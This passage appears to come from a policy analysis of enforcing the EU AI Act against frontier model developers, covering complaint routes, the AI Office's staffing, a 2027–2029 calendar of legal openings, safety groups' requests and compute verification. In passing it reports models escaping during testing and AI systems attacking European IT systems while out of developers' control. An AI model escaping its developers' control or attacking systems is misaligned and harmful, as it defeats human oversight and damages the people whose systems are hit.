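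Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during testing. The Act applies to companies that place models on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". If the EU's courts rule that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, only an amendment could close the gap.

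The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, though the two figures may include some of the same people. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints for the next few years because such a small team cannot check every company.

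### Who can bring a case to the AI Office

Under Article 89, only downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on a model, can formally allege a breach concerning that model, and they must give facts and reasons. Anyone else can use a public complaint tool, but its legal basis, Article 85, concerns AI systems rather than models. A safety organisation can therefore complain about a chatbot that the AI Office supervises, but it would need a downstream company as a partner to complain formally about the underlying model. It can still send the AI Office evidence informally, and whistleblowers can use the office's confidential channel.

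A national market surveillance authority that wants the AI Office to investigate an AI system must send its request through its country's single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission who theirs was. For models, Article 88 lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers but sets no deadline for a reply, whereas the rule for systems sets a deadline of four months.

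The scientific panel gives advocates a more direct way to prompt an investigation of a model. The Commission selects its members, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The AI Office may then evaluate the model after informing the AI Board, but it doesn't have to. Governments have no representatives on the panel, but they can hire its experts for their own enforcement at the rates the Commission pays.

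Companies, civil society groups and academics, but not governments, sit on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. Its co-chairs until late 2028 are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. In November the Forum considered AI companions and AI agents as subjects for its advice. Advocates who want the Forum to work on agents would do well to approach its members before it chooses.

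Each EU government has one representative on the AI Board. The Council Presidency has chaired the Board until now, but under rules the Board endorsed in November, members will elect a chair for two years. The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under those rules. A small state that wins the election could shape the Board's agenda for two years, rather than the six months a Presidency lasts.

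### The calendar from 2027

The table lists the main openings in roughly the order in which advocates need to act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 112, which schedules the reviews of the AI Act.

| Opening | Legal basis | Who decides | What can change | What cannot | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural act for AI systems under the AI Office | Articles 75c(8) and 75d(3) | Commission, after a committee vote | Access to the case file and time limits for fines | The size of fines, or any duty on models | Before the vote, perhaps in January 2027 |
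| First elected chair of the AI Board | The Board's rules of procedure | Member states' representatives | Who runs the meetings | The Board's advisory role | Before early March 2027 |
| Duties reach models released before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) | AI Office | What it expects from developers of older models | The date, 2 August 2027, without a new law | Spring 2027 |
| Revision of the Code of Practice | Article 56 | AI Office organises it; companies choose whether to sign | Commitments on testing, reporting and security | Duties in the Act | Before the AI Office picks drafters; the Act sets no date |
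| EU budget for 2028–2034 | Article 312 of the EU's functioning treaty | All governments, with Parliament's consent | Money for staff | Duties on developers | Before leaders settle the totals, probably in 2027 |
| Compute threshold | Article 51(3) | Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or Council | The figure of 10^25, and extra indicators | Duties on models above it | Before the Commission sets its yearly priorities; no deadline |
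| Evaluation of the AI Office, due 2 August 2028 | Article 112(5) | Commission | Its case for more powers or staff | The law itself | End of 2027 |
| Commission's power to change the threshold after 1 August 2029 | Article 97 | Parliament or Council can oppose renewal | Whether the Commission keeps the power | The threshold itself | About 1 May 2029 |
| General review of the Act, due 2 August 2029 | Article 112(3) | Commission reports and may propose changes | Potentially any part of the Act | Anything, until Parliament and Council agree | End of 2028 |
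| Council Presidencies: Lithuania and Greece (2027), Italy and Latvia (2028), Luxembourg and the Netherlands (2029) | Council decision on the rota | Government in the chair | When the Council takes up a file, and its compromise texts | Anything the Commission has not proposed | About nine months before each term |

Companies are probably too late to get the August 2027 date for older models postponed. The 2026 amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have had to propose a postponement by about 25 November 2026. Lawmakers can move faster under an urgent procedure, but advocates who support the date have little to do except watch for such a proposal. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) already advises developers to work out which of their models benefit from the transition.

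The European elections of June 2029 leave less time for larger changes. If the Commission proposed an amendment with its August 2028 evaluation, Parliament would have about eight months before it stopped work for the campaign. That was enough time for the 2026 amendment but would be far too little for a law on the scale of the original Act. A new duty on developers would have the best chance if its supporters gave the Commission a short, fully drafted clause by the end of 2027. The new Parliament and Commission would deal with the review due in August 2029.

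Italy will chair the Council while the Commission prepares the 2028 evaluation. In November 2023, under the same prime minister who governs now, Italy signed the paper against binding rules on foundation models. Van Gruisen found that officials draft a Presidency's agenda at least nine months ahead, so advocates who want Italy to put frontier models on its agenda should talk to its ministries by about April 2027. The nine-month point has already passed for the Lithuanian and Greek presidencies.

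### What safety organisations want

In November 2026 The Future Society, the French safety organisation CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems while out of their developers' control. They asked for full enforcement of the existing rules, a capacity to check developers' claims, and EU support for Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board.

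AI Founders reports that eight safety think tanks want the Commission to have 160 enforcement staff by 2030. In its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), WeMove Europe asks for proof of safety before companies build or release their most powerful systems, and for a temporary pause in developing dangerous ones. The Red Lines campaign wants governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross.

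| Request | Who asks | What could grant it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed | November letter | Articles 91 to 93 and 101, already in force | AI Office and Commission |
| Check claims about training compute and test results | November letter | Information requests now; a delegated act on measuring compute | Commission |
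| Support the Technology Stability Board | November letter | An international agreement | National leaders and the Commission |
| 160 enforcement staff by 2030 | Eight think tanks | The 2028–2034 budget and the yearly budgets within it | Governments and Parliament |
| Protect the identity of complainants | Future of Life Institute | The procedural act for AI systems, for those complaints only | Commission and committee |
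| Proof of safety before release, and a pause | WeMove Europe | A new law or a treaty | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal |
| Red lines | Red Lines | An international agreement; for some uses, a new ban in Article 5 | Governments; for a ban, the EU lawmakers |

The November letter went to the national leaders in the European Council, who could grant only part of what it requested. The European Council cannot pass laws or fine developers, and the Commission is responsible for enforcement, the letter's main request. But the leaders can support Canada's proposal, and they settle the main figures of the EU budget, which will pay for any capacity to check developers' claims.

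The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but gives no number. Every government has to agree to the 2028–2034 budget, so any one of them can block it. If they reach no deal by the end of 2027, the 2027 spending limits continue. Funding would then stay at roughly its present level, which would make it hard to go from 36 staff to 160.

### Verified reporting of training compute

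Of these requests, checking how much computing power a developer used could go furthest under existing law. Developers must already record this figure in their technical documentation and notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. But the AI Office gets the figure from the developer, whose duties depend on it.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 4,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, but in practice they spend much of the time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% of full speed the total is 1.4 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, while at 25% it is 0.9 × 10^25, below it. Outsiders may be able to estimate the number of chips and the length of training, but only the developer has the records that show what percentage of full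 speed the chips reached.

The AI Office can already ask developers for chip logs, the dates of training runs and data-centre bills, and a false answer can lead to a fine. Outside researchers could help by publishing estimates of training compute for models whose developers have not notified the Commission. If an estimate is well above the threshold, they could take it to the scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office that the model seems to meet the criteria for systemic risk.

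A common method would make developers' compute figures comparable and easier to verify. Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt a delegated act on how developers measure and calculate the compute they document. The act could settle, for example, whether experiments and the generation of artificial training data count towards the total. It is up to the Commission to start this work, so an organisation that wants the act should send Commission officials a draft method during 2027, with worked examples from real training runs if a developer will share them.

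The delegated act probably could not make chip makers or cloud companies confirm a developer's figures, because the duties in this part of the Act fall on model providers. Requiring an independent audit of every figure would also go beyond setting a method of measurement. Signatories could agree to such audits in a revised Code, but a binding rule would require amending the Act. Developers can object that detailed records reveal what a model cost and how they trained it. That is a good reason to keep the records confidential, but the AI Office already handles more sensitive material when it examines model weights.

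Verifying compute would mainly prevent companies from avoiding the stricter duties with a conveniently low estimate. It would not measure how dangerous a model is, since a very capable model can stay below the threshold.

### Small staffs, closed meetings and a larger industry

Advocates have to work through institutions that companies know better. In 2023 industry had far more meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament than civil society did. No comparable count exists of meetings with the AI Office since August 2026. The more than 30 companies that received requests from the AI Office now correspond with it formally, and advocates cannot see that correspondence.

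Several of the new bodies also meet in private. The Commission publishes summaries of AI Board meetings, but usually not what each government said. Only signatories attend the taskforce on the Code of Practice. Civil society groups sit on the Advisory Forum, but it can only advise.

An organisation with two or three policy staff cannot follow everything in the calendar. Work on the budget, the Code and a method for measuring compute would overlap during 2027, and each needs different contacts. A small organisation would probably do better to choose one and give officials something they lack, such as a tested method, than to comment on all three.

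### The case against further duties

Many European business leaders and scientists think the EU already asks too much. In October 2026, 59 of them sent national leaders an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), whose first priority is "Simplification over Suffocation". They argue that Europe has only a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. Like the safety organisations, they see the 2028–2034 budget as the deadline that matters, but they want the budget to fund investment and talent.

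The burden on European companies depends on which duty advocates ask for. Checking the figures of developers above the compute threshold would add little, because most of those developers are American. Lowering the threshold would add more, because it could bring in smaller European developers. If the Commission delayed a release, European firms that build on American models could also suffer. The signatories of the November letter argue that their measures would benefit European companies, but this is more plausible for enforcement against the largest developers than for new duties on everyone.

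Another objection is that there is too little evidence to justify new duties. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and nobody yet knows whether the existing duties, properly enforced, would have prevented the summer's incidents. This is a strong argument for waiting before adding duties, but a weak one against more staff or verified figures, which would supply the missing evidence.

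CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticises the Commission for postponing the high-risk rules because standards were late, when Article 41 allowed it to write temporary specifications instead. CeSIA fears that the postponement will encourage companies to ask for further delays. Asking to amend the duties on AI models would carry a similar risk, since Parliament and the Council could use the same amendment to weaken them. Advocates therefore have a reason to press for use of the Act's existing powers before seeking amendments.

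The AI Office's publications will partly determine how much evidence the public has by 2028. The Office must publish its final decisions on the AI systems it supervises, with the company's name and any penalty. The July 2026 regulation on models does not require the Office to publish even summaries of its evaluations.
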